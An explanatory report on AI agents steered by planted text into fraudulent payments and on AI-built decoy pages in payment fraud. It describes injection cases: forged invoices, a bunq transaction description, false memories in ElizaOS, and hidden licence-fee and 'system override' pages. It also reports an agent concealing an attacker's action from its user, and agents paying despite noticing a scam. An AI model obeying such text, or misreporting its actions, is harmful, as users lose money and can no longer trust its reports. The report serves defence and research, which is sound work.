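# Fraudulent payments by AI agents through prompt injection, and AI-generated decoy pages in adversary-in-the-middle payment fraud

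## How AI agents pay, and the two kinds of fraud

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. Some agents can now spend their users' money, which has made a new kind of theft possible. A criminal plants text where an agent will read it, and the text causes the agent to pay the criminal. An older kind of fraud targets human shoppers. The criminal's server relays the session between a shopper and a real payment service, and collects card details and security codes. Criminals now use generative models to build parts of this operation, including harmless-looking pages that hide it from investigators.

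Spending by agents grew very fast in 2026, from almost nothing. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders in its network of shops between November 26 and 30 as in the previous year's peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for purchases people made directly. About half of the agent orders came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta had introduced only in September. The sums are still small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe handled $40 billion in payments over the same days of 2025, so the agents' share was probably around 0.05%.

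More AI agents are gaining the ability to pay. Konrad (2026) reports in *Data* that Link, the Stripe service that stores shoppers' payment details, worked with about 200 agents by mid-October, up from about 70 in September. But Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that only 23% of adults trusted AI to handle a transaction, although 54% had used it for at least one shopping task.

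### One purchase, from request to settlement

Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder a water filter for less than $40. The agent works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks into steps. The model first receives the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and the user's request. The agent may also fetch background material from a database, and the model may write out its reasoning about what to do next. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request to outside software that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs. The model cannot open a web page or move money by itself, so the software around it carries out the call.

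Here the first tool call is a search for the filter's part number. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, which is all the text the model is working from at that moment. The loop then repeats as the agent opens a shop's page, reads the price and delivery terms, perhaps looks at a second shop, and puts the filter in the cart.

An agent pays with a tool call of the same form as the one it used to search. The call names a payee, an amount (say $34.50) and a means of payment. Before the money moves, someone has to authorise the payment, which means permitting that particular payment. This is separate from proving who is paying. A password or a fingerprint can show that the right customer is present, but not that the customer wanted $34.50 to go to this shop.

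A user can authorise each purchase individually or give permission in advance, for instance by telling the agent to reorder whenever the price drops below $40 or by signing a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy. When Muse pays through Link, the user approves each purchase in the chat, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026).

The shop then sends the charge through its payment processor and the card network to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. That bank checks the card and the available funds, and looks for signs of fraud. It may also ask for further proof through 3-D Secure, the card networks' system for checking an online payer, often with a code or an app prompt. If the bank approves the charge, the shop ships the filter. Settlement, the movement of money from the issuing bank to the shop's bank, usually follows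 within a few days.

None of these later parties sees what the agent read. The issuing bank sees a card, a shop and an amount. If a sentence on a web page changed the agent's choice of shop, the payment record does not include that sentence.

Some AI agents shop through a store's own pages as a person would, filling in the checkout forms. Others use a commerce protocol, a standard interface that gives agents direct access to the store's checkout. On Forter's network, agents placed 15% of their orders through stores' own pages in the week of September 7, 2026, and 80% in the week of November 23, after Muse had arrived. The shift matters for security because an agent that uses ordinary pages reads whatever text they contain, including customer reviews and advertisements.

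### Cards, bank transfers and wallets

When a payment goes wrong, the means of payment largely decides who can still stop it or get the money back.

| Means of payment | Who can stop it before it completes | Who can reverse it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stored card | The cardholder, if the agent asks first; the shop or its payment processor; the issuing bank | The shop, with a refund; the issuing bank, with a chargeback that the shop can contest |
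| Bank transfer | The account holder, if the agent or the bank asks first; the sending bank | Usually the recipient or the recipient's bank, at the sending bank's request |
| Cryptocurrency wallet that signs by itself | Whoever controls the wallet, mostly through limits chosen in advance | The recipient alone, though an exchange or a token's issuer can sometimes freeze the funds |

A card gives the payer the most protection when a payment goes wrong. In a chargeback, the cardholder disputes a charge, and the issuing bank takes the money back from the shop's bank under the card network's rules. Those rules mainly cover problems such as stolen cards and undelivered goods. They don't clearly cover an agent that had permission to use its owner's card but bought the wrong thing from the wrong seller. Collins (2026) reports in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* that major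 US banks have already told customers they won't protect them if an agent makes a mistake or an attacker hacks it.

An agent can pay without receiving the card number. FinWave Japan reports that Link's arrangement with Muse keeps card details from the agent, and that for shops that do not support Link, it issues a virtual card with a substitute number. This limits what a thief can steal from the agent, but it does not help if the agent asks to pay the wrong shop.

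With a bank transfer, the payer's side pushes money out of the account, so the agent needs access to that account, often through the customer's own login. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, a reporter for Axios explained that large US banks were finding agents they had never vetted inside customers' accounts in October 2026, and that in many cases the customer had given the agent a username and password. A bank can hold or refuse a transfer that looks odd. Once the money has gone, the sending bank can ask the receiving bank to return it, but by then the recipient's account may be empty. Instant transfers finish in seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to notice a problem.

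A wallet is software that holds the keys for signing cryptocurrency payments. A signature both proves control of the account and authorises the payment. The network checks that the signature is valid and that the funds exist, but no bank checks whether the owner intended the payment. If an agent can use the wallet without a person's approval, its tool call in effect authorises the payment. Once the network has confirmed the payment, no operator can reverse it.

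In 2025, researchers at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation tested an attack on such agents using ElizaOS, an open-source framework popular among cryptocurrency traders. They planted false memories in the stored context that its agents consult. In Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks*, Shaw Walters, who created ElizaOS, said administrators can require validation and authentication before an agent pays. Atharv Singh Patlan, a lead co-author of the study, replied that the planted memory changes where a transfer goes when the real administrator orders one, rather than setting off random transfers. The transfer would therefore pass a check on who gave the order, and the attacker would still get the money. Patlan's reply does not show that a check on the payee would fail.

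### Why planted text can steer a model

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model, as when a customer tries to persuade a shop's refund agent to issue an undeserved refund. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material that the agent retrieves, such as a web page, an invoice or an email, and so doesn't need access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction.

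Indirect injection is the greater worry for someone whose agent can pay, because the person typing the requests is usually the one whose money is at stake and so has little reason to attack the agent. Researchers have also shifted their attention towards indirect injection. It was the subject of 20 of the 37 papers on attacks that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025.

*LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) groups prompt injection with older attacks on systems that carry data and commands on the same channel. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who could whistle the right tone could control the switch. Schneier writes that AT&T ended this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Another example is SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary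 form field.

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar cure exists. A programmer can send commands and data to a database separately, so that nothing in the data can run as a command. A language model has no such division. It receives the system prompt, the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each new token from all those before it.

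Developers put markers around retrieved text to label it as data, and they train models to give the user's instructions priority. Both measures make an attack harder. But the markers are only more text in the same sequence, and a trained model is less likely to follow a planted instruction but still can. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a competition for the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs each part of the context against the rest. Planted text succeeds when it draws enough of that weight away from the developer's instructions.

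An agent that makes payments can't ignore every instruction in what it retrieves, because an invoice is supposed to tell it whom to pay, how much and by when. A user who says "pay this invoice" has asked the agent to act on what the document contains. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks, and they found that existing tests mostly leave them out. A forged account number on an invoice looks just like a real one, and it need not be phrased as a command.

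David C prefers to see the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Conventional confused deputies can be fixed, but David C regards language models as inherently confusable and expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C therefore advises developers to limit what the model can do through software that does not depend on the model's judgement. The forecast could turn out wrong, but it is the safer assumption for anyone who connects a model to a bank account today.

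### Relayed sessions and decoy pages

In adversary-in-the-middle (AiTM) fraud, which doesn't require an AI agent, the criminal's server relays the session between a victim and a real service. Criminals often use a reverse proxy, a server that fetches pages from another site and passes them on, and that can read and change them in transit. The victim might follow a link to an address that resembles a hotel's booking site, see what appears to be the usual page, and enter a card number, then a one-time code when prompted.

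A traditional phishing page collects details for later use, but a one-time code has usually expired by then. A live relay gives the criminal the code while it still works. The Payments Association's *Adversary-in-the-middle fraud* (2025), written for the payments industry, describes the digital form as relatively rare within fraud as a whole but growing.

Such a site has to stay online long enough to earn money, and security companies constantly scan the web for fraud. A decoy page is a harmless page that a fraud site shows to scanners and investigators instead of the fraudulent one. In June, Lagonsin (2026), in *NCC Group flags AI fraud platform Kitana in attacks*, reported that the security company NCC Group had discovered a platform called Kitana. Kitana uses AI-generated decoys, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kitana Shows How AI Is Reshaping Adversary-in-the-Middle Fraud*. In this kind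 of fraud, the criminal uses AI to produce the decoys, and the victim may never have used an AI agent.

### Two frauds with ordinary-looking records

In an injected payment, the customer has connected the agent, stored the card and perhaps agreed to let the agent make small purchases without asking. The agent then uses these genuine credentials to make a payment they permit, but to a payee the customer never wanted. In a relayed session, the real cardholder is at the keyboard and means to pay a real business, but gives the card data and the code to a criminal's server.

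A bank that looks only at its own records may find little wrong with either kind of payment. An injected payment may involve a valid card, a familiar customer and a plausible amount, and a relayed one may involve the right card number and a correct code entered on time.

The defences against the two frauds differ more than the records do. A passkey, a login credential that works only on the web domain for which the customer created it, can stop a relay from logging in through a lookalike address. It does not prevent an injected payment, because the login is genuine. An allowlist, a fixed list of permitted payees, can stop an agent from paying anyone else, but it does not protect a shopper who types a card number into the wrong page. For an injected payment, investigators need the text that the agent read before it paid, and for a relayed one, they need the address of the site where the shopper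 entered the card.

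## How text an agent reads becomes a payment it makes

Suppose an electricity company emails a customer a bill for €180, and the customer tells an AI agent to pay it. The agent opens the email and the attached invoice, and may also look up the company's payment page. Other people wrote everything it reads there, and if one of them is a criminal, five things must happen before the criminal's text costs the customer money. The agent must retrieve the text, the text must enter the model's context, the text must affect the agent's plan, the model must fill in a payment call, and software must execute or sign that call.

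### Five steps from text to payment

An agent can retrieve an attacker's text without any mistake by the user. The attacker only has to put the text where an ordinary request will lead the agent. If the text is in an email, the agent's email tool returns the message, sometimes including parts that the user's screen would not show.

Once the email is in the model's context, it stays there while the agent works, so a sentence in it can affect a payment the agent makes several tool calls later.

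The model then plans what to do. Planted text can replace a step in the plan or add one, such as paying a fee before the bill. It can also leave the steps unchanged and alter only a fact they depend on. A log of the agent's plan would then still show "pay the electricity bill", even if the money was about to go to the wrong account.

Next, the model fills in the payment call. *The Show-Up Attack* (2026), a study of agents that work in teams, includes the instructions for a test agent that handles payments. Under these instructions, if the agent has only a person's name, it looks up the payment handle in the user's contacts. If an order already contains a handle, the agent uses it without a lookup, so whoever wrote the order chooses the payee.

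In this case, the agent does exactly what the user asked. It copies an account number from an untrusted document into a call that the payment software trusts, and nothing in between checks the number. Wang and colleagues argue that the usual idea of prompt injection, in which a model mistakes data for instructions, does not cover this.

The last step is executing the payment. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an open-source banking assistant that almost reached this step. An automated attack tool wrote a note on an invoice from a genuine supplier, and a simulated user asked the assistant to help pay it. The assistant retrieved the invoice, selected the attacker as the payee and chose a payment method. It then asked the user to confirm, as its developer's instructions required, and the test ended before any money moved.

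None of the 12 runs of this test ended in a payment, but the simulated user never answered a confirmation request. The result shows that the confirmation step held up the payment, but doesn't show how often the model chose the wrong payee. A real user who recognised the supplier's bill and the amount might well have approved it.

A wallet that signs automatically has no such pause. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, calls this route "prompt-to-transaction". *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tests Google's payment protocol for agents, points out that signed mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that led to it.

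An agent's report to its user is weak evidence of what the agent did. In a banking example from *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), the user asked for the total spent in one month. The agent replied with the total, $1,050, but didn't mention that it had also carried out an attacker's instruction. A defender therefore needs the record of tool calls as well as the conversation.

These routes are easier to find by working backwards from the money. A defender can start with every tool that moves money, including indirectly, by saving a new payee, changing a standing order or issuing a refund. For each detail in a call to one of these tools, the defender lists where the agent could get it, and then who can write to those places. The electricity company's account number, for instance, might come from the user's saved payees, the invoice or a web page. If the agent can't add payees, only someone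 with access to the user's account can change the saved number, but almost anyone can email an invoice. The list also has to include text that supplies no payment details, because anything in the agent's context can change its plan.

### Who can write what the agent reads

Many of these places accept text from strangers in normal use. Zhou and colleagues catalogue such entry points in ten working applications, and Mao and colleagues do the same for agents with wallets. The table below covers the main entry points.

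| What the agent reads | Who can write to it | What false text could change |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and their metadata (titles, descriptions and other text meant for software) | The site's owner, advertisers, and anyone who can post there | The site on which the agent pays |
| Emails and invoices | Anyone who can email the user or submit an invoice | The payee, the amount or the due date |
| Product listings and reviews | Sellers, and anyone who can post a review | The product or seller that the agent chooses |
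| Transaction descriptions | Anyone who can send the user money | What the agent reports about the account, or what it thinks the user owes |
| Tool output | The tool's operator, and anyone whose data the tool passes on | A price, a balance or a payment address |
| Stored memory | The user, the agent, and other people whose messages the agent saves | The payee in later payments |

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites where criminals had hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

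In one test, Zhou and colleagues gave a shopping agent limits on what it could buy and let four attack tools post reviews and listings as an outside seller. The agent placed an order that broke those limits in all 12 runs. Planted text in invoices and notes never got the same shop's merchant agent to issue an unauthorised refund. In another application, planted social media posts led an agent that could send cryptocurrency to make an improper payment in 7 of 36 runs. Most of these payments were giveaways to people who did not qualify or who received too much.

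The agents in these tests ran on GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, small models from 2025, so the success rates probably don't apply to the strongest models of late 2026. But the entry points still exist, because a shopping agent still has to read listings that sellers write.

Cryptocurrency adds its own entry points. Mao and colleagues list token names, descriptions of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and transaction notes, all of which an agent may read before deciding whether to trade. Even in an honest sale under x402, a protocol for paying per web request, the seller's server answers the agent's request with machine-readable instructions that give the price and the payment address. The agent pays and then repeats the request.

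Memory is different because the agent writes much of it. An agent may save part of an email or chat and retrieve it weeks later as a record of its own experience. By then, the saved text may no longer show that a stranger wrote it.

### The €0.02 transfer to a bunq customer

The sender of a payment writes its transaction description, so the description can carry an attack even though the bank stores it and shows it in its own app. In April 2026 the security company Blue41 described a test of this entry point at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers.

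*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker's only action was to send a bunq customer €0.02 with injected text in the description. When the customer later asked bunq's AI assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant retrieved them, including the attacker's, and passed them to the model. The assistant then showed the customer a phishing message disguised as a request from the bank to log in again.

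In the test, the planted text got into the model's context and changed the assistant's answer, but it did not produce a payment call, so the victim's money did not move. To steal anything, a criminal would still have needed the customer to act on the message. That may not be hard, because the message, unlike an ordinary phishing email, appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions.

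bunq already had filters in place. Blue41 found that they caught a crude injection with high confidence but missed a more careful one, which looked much like an ordinary transaction description when read by itself. It became dangerous only after the assistant had put it into the model's context. Blue41 and bunq then discussed fixes, such as giving the model fewer transaction fields and restricting links in its answers, and confirmed that the changes bunq made had closed the hole.

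Vissers and Van hamme warn that the risk grows with what an assistant can do. For the same €0.02, an attacker could do much more if the assistant could make transfers without asking.

### Four effects on a €180 bill

Once planted text reaches an agent that can pay, the payment can go wrong in several ways. In each row of this table, the user has asked for a single payment of €180 to the electricity company.

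| Effect of the planted text | What the agent does | What the user pays |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses another action | Sends money to a stranger instead of paying the bill | €500 to the criminal, nothing to the company |
| The payee or amount changes | Pays the bill, but to the account number in a forged invoice | €180 to the criminal, nothing to the company |
| A fee seems necessary | Pays a "processing fee" to a separate account, then pays the bill | €25 to the criminal, €180 to the company |
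| The agent takes a fake service for the real one | Pays on a copy of the company's website | €180 to the criminal, who may also get the card details |

A switched action is the easiest of these to notice. The user asked for a bill payment, but the log shows a transfer of a different amount to an unknown person. The other three look much more like what the user wanted. A rule that no payment may exceed €180 would stop only the €500 transfer. Even a rule that the amount must match the bill would allow payments to the forged account number or through the fake website.

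Agents can also overpay when nobody has injected a command. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) had 12 models buy data from simulated sellers with real payments in USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. When sellers asked for a second payment for data the agents had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. They also accepted 60 of 343 quotes that were above the seller's list price.

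The results varied widely between models. GPT-6 Astra fell for none of the traps in 127 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to all nine. Chen and colleagues ran each task only once per model, and they work for BlockRun, which runs the service that connected the agents to the models. The sums were tiny, often a tenth of a cent, but paying an electricity bill twice would be the same kind of mistake. Checking past receipts would reveal the duplicate.

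An invented fee can be hard to spot because the agent also completes the real task correctly. *CoDeL* (2026) gives an example in which a landlord writes to tell a tenant to raise a standing order to €1,350 a month. The attacker leaves that genuine instruction unchanged and adds another to make a one-off payment of €50 for supposed arrears. Small arrears after a rent increase are plausible, and the user would find the standing order correctly updated.

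Fraud aimed at people can work on agents too. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and sent agents to them with ordinary tasks. Across six models, agents completed the harmful action on 11% to 35% of the sites. They made payments more readily than they gave away passwords or wallet details. One agent sent a private owner a $150 deposit for a rental even though, according to the site, the deposit would not count towards the price.

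When Wu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether a site was a scam, the models identified 88% to 100% of the scam sites. So the agents could often detect the fraud but did not avoid it while carrying out a task. Some flagged the terms as suspicious and then went ahead, citing the user's request for the purchase.

For about half the sites, the researchers added the warning sign themselves so that it would appear before the payment. Real scams may give no such warning, and would then presumably fool agents more often. Each test also began with the agent already on the scam site, so these rates do not measure how often an agent would reach such a site.

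Wu and colleagues describe a sponsored listing that appeared at the top of Google's search results in 2026 and led to a fake shop under the name of ALDI, the supermarket chain. The shop offered a television on wheels, which the real chain did not sell in Australia. An agent that searches for a company's payment page could likewise follow an advertisement to a fake one.

### Where the agent's reasoning goes wrong

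The four effects describe what happens to the money. Wang and colleagues classify attacks into five types by the part of the agent's work that the planted text corrupts, which helps a defender see why the agent made the payment.

Their "action switching" and "parameter manipulation" match the first two rows of the table above. In action switching, the planted text gets the agent to use a different tool. In parameter manipulation, the agent uses the right tool but takes a false value from what it reads. For example, a user wants to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a false correction to the total makes the agent send too much.

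"Branch divergence" exploits a conditional instruction. Suppose a user asks the agent to transfer money only if the balance is above $5,000. The account holds $100, but a transaction description gives a false balance above $5,000, so the agent makes the transfer. "Reasoning corruption" interferes with a comparison or calculation. If a user wants to give a rebate to the client who made the largest payment, planted text can name the attacker as that client.

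In "delegation exploitation", the attacker adds a command to a document the user has told the agent to follow, and so takes advantage of the user's own permission. Telling an agent to "do whatever the electricity company's letter asks" makes this attack much easier than asking it to pay €180 to a saved payee, which gives the letter far less influence.

Wang and colleagues then tested eight defences on an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. The strongest defences almost eliminated action switching and delegation exploitation, but did little against the other three types of attack. Those defences mostly check whether the agent may use a given tool. In the dinner example, the user did ask for a transfer, so the fraudulent payment passes the check.

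### False memories in ElizaOS

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) report the ElizaOS study in full in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*. They began with a simple attack on an agent that had a wallet and answered replies on the social network X. In one reply, they asked for a small transfer of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The agent sent it, first on a test network and then on the main network with real money.

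The researchers then had the software label outside text as data, and told the model not to follow instructions within those labels. This stopped the attack unless the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. ElizaOS saved past conversations and transactions in one database and added them to the model's context. With a real transfer in that history, a stranger's request for another no longer seemed out of place.

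An attacker could exploit this by inventing the history. The researchers sent the agent a Discord message containing a made-up record of earlier exchanges and ending with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question, but it saved the whole message. When a different user later asked the same agent on X to transfer ether, it retrieved the false record and sent the ether to the attacker's address. This transfer took place on a test network.

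The false record affected someone on a different service who had never seen it, because the agent kept a single memory for all its users. In another experiment, the researchers wrote a false entry directly into an agent's database, and it redirected a transfer on a test network. Patlan and colleagues consider this attack harder, because it requires access to the database, but realistic, since many ElizaOS agents keep their memory in online storage.

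To measure the problem beyond single demonstrations, the researchers built a test called CrAIBench. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks, such as transfers, trades and votes, and 564 attacks on them. They ran it on four models from 2024 and early 2025, placing the attack either in data the agent retrieved or in the agent's memory. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

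False memories succeeded more often than attacks in retrieved data on all four models. Attacks in retrieved data almost never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest model. False memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced reasoning model.

The experiment's design may explain part of that gap. The attacks in retrieved data came with a conspicuous appeal for attention, which a good model can learn to distrust, while a neutral sentence introduced the memories. The researchers put the false memories directly into the model's context, so the 55.1% measures what happens after an attacker has planted a false memory, which an attacker might fail to do. All four models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

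Telling the agent to ask for confirmation before each payment gave limited protection. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, an article for Princeton's AI lab, d’Oleire Uquillas explains that the agent did ask, but offered the attacker's address as the default. A user who sees a long string of letters and digits has little reason to suspect it. A confirmation request would be more useful if it also showed where the address came from and whether the user had paid it before.

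Extra training worked better. When Patlan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on examples of false memories, the success rate across 121 attacks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model remained about as good at its ordinary work. But those attacks targeted single-step tasks. The researchers did not test the trained model on multi-step tasks, and paying a bill usually takes several steps.

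## Injected payment instructions found on websites and in email

Researchers have made agents pay by planting text in reviews, social media posts and stored memories. Their experiments don't show whether criminals do the same or earn anything from it. Security companies published several reports on criminal use in 2026, but some describe cases as if the attack had succeeded when nobody saw an agent pay.

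### Four grades of evidence

A reader can grade such a report by checking how far along the attack its evidence reaches.

| Grade | What the investigators need | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Text found | A copy of the page or email that contains the instruction | Whether any agent read it or would obey it |
| Obeyed in a test | A record of an agent doing what the text asked, under known conditions | Whether agents in ordinary use have similar models, tools and limits |
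| Obeyed in real use | A record from someone's working agent that connects the text to a payment call | Whether the payment went through |
| Money lost | A payment record that matches the agent's call | Whether the victim will get the money back |

The €0.02 transfer to a bunq customer, for instance, counts as obeyed in a test because security researchers staged it. The ElizaOS attack also counts as obeyed in a test, even though that agent sent real ether.

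A record of money reaching a criminal's account doesn't by itself show that injected instructions caused an AI agent to send it. People may have sent the money, and the account may have been used for several frauds. Severity ratings don't show this either, because they usually describe how much harm an attack would do if it worked.

### A $3 licence and a copy of DeBank

The Zscaler report, which Mascellino covered on July 6, 2026, describes two campaigns. In one, a criminal built a website that looked like the documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code, and filled it with search terms about installing packages and fixing errors so it would rank higher in search results.

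Suppose an agent is fixing a user's code and follows one of those results. According to the page, a missing licence key is causing the error, and a $3.00 developer licence will fix it. Zscaler found that the site accepted either card payment through Stripe or a transfer of about 0.0012 ether to a fixed wallet address. After a successful transfer, the site generated a fake key, so the agent would appear to have received what it paid for.

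The criminal put these instructions in text invisible to people viewing the page and in metadata meant for search engines. Zscaler suggests that some agents may give such metadata extra weight. The visible page showed human developers the same payment options, so the criminal could earn money from the site even if no agent followed the instructions.

The fee is invented, and it is hard to catch because it is small. An agent with permission to make small purchases could pay $3 without asking anyone. A developer who noticed the charge later might mistake it for a real licence fee.

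Zscaler linked the site to ten repositories on GitHub, where programmers share code. Each repository led to a similar website. Judging by their names, the repositories offered help with tasks that someone might give to an agent, such as booking restaurant tables, watching for new sneakers and automating visa applications.

The other campaign impersonated DeBank, a service that tracks people's holdings in blockchain-based financial services. The fake site had a lookalike address, and its metadata falsely named the real DeBank as its publisher. Hidden text instructed models to treat the site as authoritative and to rank it first for searches about logging in to DeBank or downloading its wallet. The site did not request payment. The danger was that an agent would recommend it to a user, or save the false address and rely on it later.

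Both campaigns clearly belong in the "text found" grade, but the evidence that anyone paid is much weaker. The wallet address in the licence scam had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, and Zscaler thinks the criminal may have used the address in earlier attacks. Those payments therefore don't show that any agent bought a fake licence, though an agent could have paid by card through Stripe without the payment appearing on the blockchain.

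### What 26 models did in Zscaler's sandbox

To test whether agents would follow the licence page's instructions, Zscaler built one that could browse the web and make payments. Its standing instructions were to help developers with coding problems and to decide for itself which tools to use. The agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated test environment with no real money. Zscaler set no spending limit, to measure the greatest possible exposure.

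Zscaler tested the agent with 26 language models, and the agent made the payment with four of them: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The licence scam therefore moves up to "obeyed in a test".

None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, but people often run agents on older or cheaper models to save money. The lack of a spending limit probably made little difference, since few limits would stop a $3 charge, but it would matter more if the same trick were used to charge $300.

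Zscaler reports that four of the 26 models paid, but it gives only one outcome per model, so this result does not measure how often an attack succeeds. A model that would pay on one attempt in ten could easily be among the 22 that did not. The result is also a poor guide to how many agents in use are vulnerable, because some of the 26 models have far more users than others.

For the fake DeBank site, Zscaler removed the payment tools and asked the agent which addresses it could trust. The answer depended on what else the model had to go on:

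| What the agent had to compare | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the real DeBank site | None |
| The fake site and other web sources, but not the real site | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Two of the 26 models made a mistake, each in a different situation, and no model did when it had the real site for comparison. A user can provide that comparison by giving the agent the genuine address instead of letting it search for one.

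These results may be too favourable, because Zscaler asked the models directly to judge the sites. Wu and colleagues found that a model that can identify a scam site when asked may still fall for it during an ordinary task. An agent asked to check a DeBank balance might be less careful than one asked to look for fakes.

Zscaler describes its test results as showing "measurable real-world impact", although only the websites were real, not the payments. The AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects and classifies news reports automatically. Its entry on the Zscaler findings, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, treats the payments as real, reporting "financial losses" and describing the harm as "realized, not just potential".

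Zscaler reported no victim and no loss. The entry's text is labelled "AI generated" and carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views, but a researcher counting entries in the monitor would still count this one as a theft. The licence scam would fit better in the monitor's category for hazards, meaning events that could lead to harm.

### Running shoes, donations and $5,000

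Four months before the Zscaler report, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, a study of planted instructions it had found on live websites. Four of the cases involved payments. In one, a page advertising running shoes for $45 contained a hidden warning, disguised as a system override, that the agent would fail a test unless it bought the shoes immediately.

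*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten instructions that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites by searching for telltale phrases. Two were requests for money. Some of these cases appear in more than one company's report, so the table lists each case once.

| Where the text was | What it asked an agent to do | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
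| A false software-documentation page | Buy a $3 licence | Zscaler |
| A page selling running shoes | Buy a pair for $45 | Unit 42; the site is also on Zscaler's list |
| Two sites with the same instruction | Send $5,000 through PayPal | Unit 42; Sewani reports one of the sites |
| A site offering 3D models | Donate through a Stripe link | Unit 42 |
| Another site's metadata | Donate through a Stripe link | Sewani |
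| A script for a subscription service | Sign the user up for a paid plan | Unit 42 |

Zscaler's list of sites connected to the licence scam includes the running-shoe site that Unit 42 reported in March. If Zscaler's attribution is right, one criminal ran both and kept trying new lures over several months. Zscaler also lists eight more sites from the same group of repositories.

The licence scam is the only case with evidence beyond the discovery of the injected text. Unit 42 rates all four of its payment cases as high severity, but it bases the ratings on what the attacker wanted because it has little information about which techniques succeed. Unit 42 also found a page advertising "military glasses" with 24 attempts to make an AI advertising checker approve the scam, but it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a checker in actual use.

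Sewani makes a stronger claim about the $5,000 instruction, which gave an exact sum, a payment link and the steps to follow. Sewani concludes from this detail that the writer meant agents to carry it out immediately. But someone joking could have written the same few lines, and a sudden request for $5,000 is much easier for a model to refuse than a $3 fee that seems to solve the user's problem. Sewani also writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but does not report any agent taking one.

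In some of the other cases, it isn't clear that the author was a thief. The subscription text, for example, appears within a description of the plan on sale. Unit 42 treats it as an attempt to sign up users without their consent, but it could also be an aggressive sales pitch written for software. The user would face the same unwanted charge either way, but a seller would be easier to find and ask for a refund.

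### How common planted instructions are

Payment requests seem to be a small share of the instructions people plant for AI systems to read. In Unit 42's data, the most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unauthorised payments were not among the top three, so their share was probably below 10%.

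Google looked for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. It first searched for familiar phrases from prompt injections. Most of the matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Google then used its Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage was out of place on its page. People reviewed the results.

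The injected instructions Google reported in its April 2026 post were mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. Google also found a few instructions to steal data or delete files, but these looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. None of its categories covers payments.

Google saw the malicious category grow by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but did not report the number of cases, so the increase might amount to very few pages. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, where a stranger can easily post text that an agent will read.

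Searching for familiar phrases will find a crude command to ignore previous instructions, but it can miss text that reads like an ordinary error message and recommends a $3 licence. Such searches may therefore tend to miss the attacks most likely to fool a good model.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,300 confirmed planted instructions on 11,700 pages, whereas Google gives no count. The study analysed 1.2 billion web addresses, so this is roughly one page for every 100,000 addresses. A few templates accounted for most cases. Sewani also noticed shared templates and took them as a sign of organised tools, but site owners may have copied text from one another.

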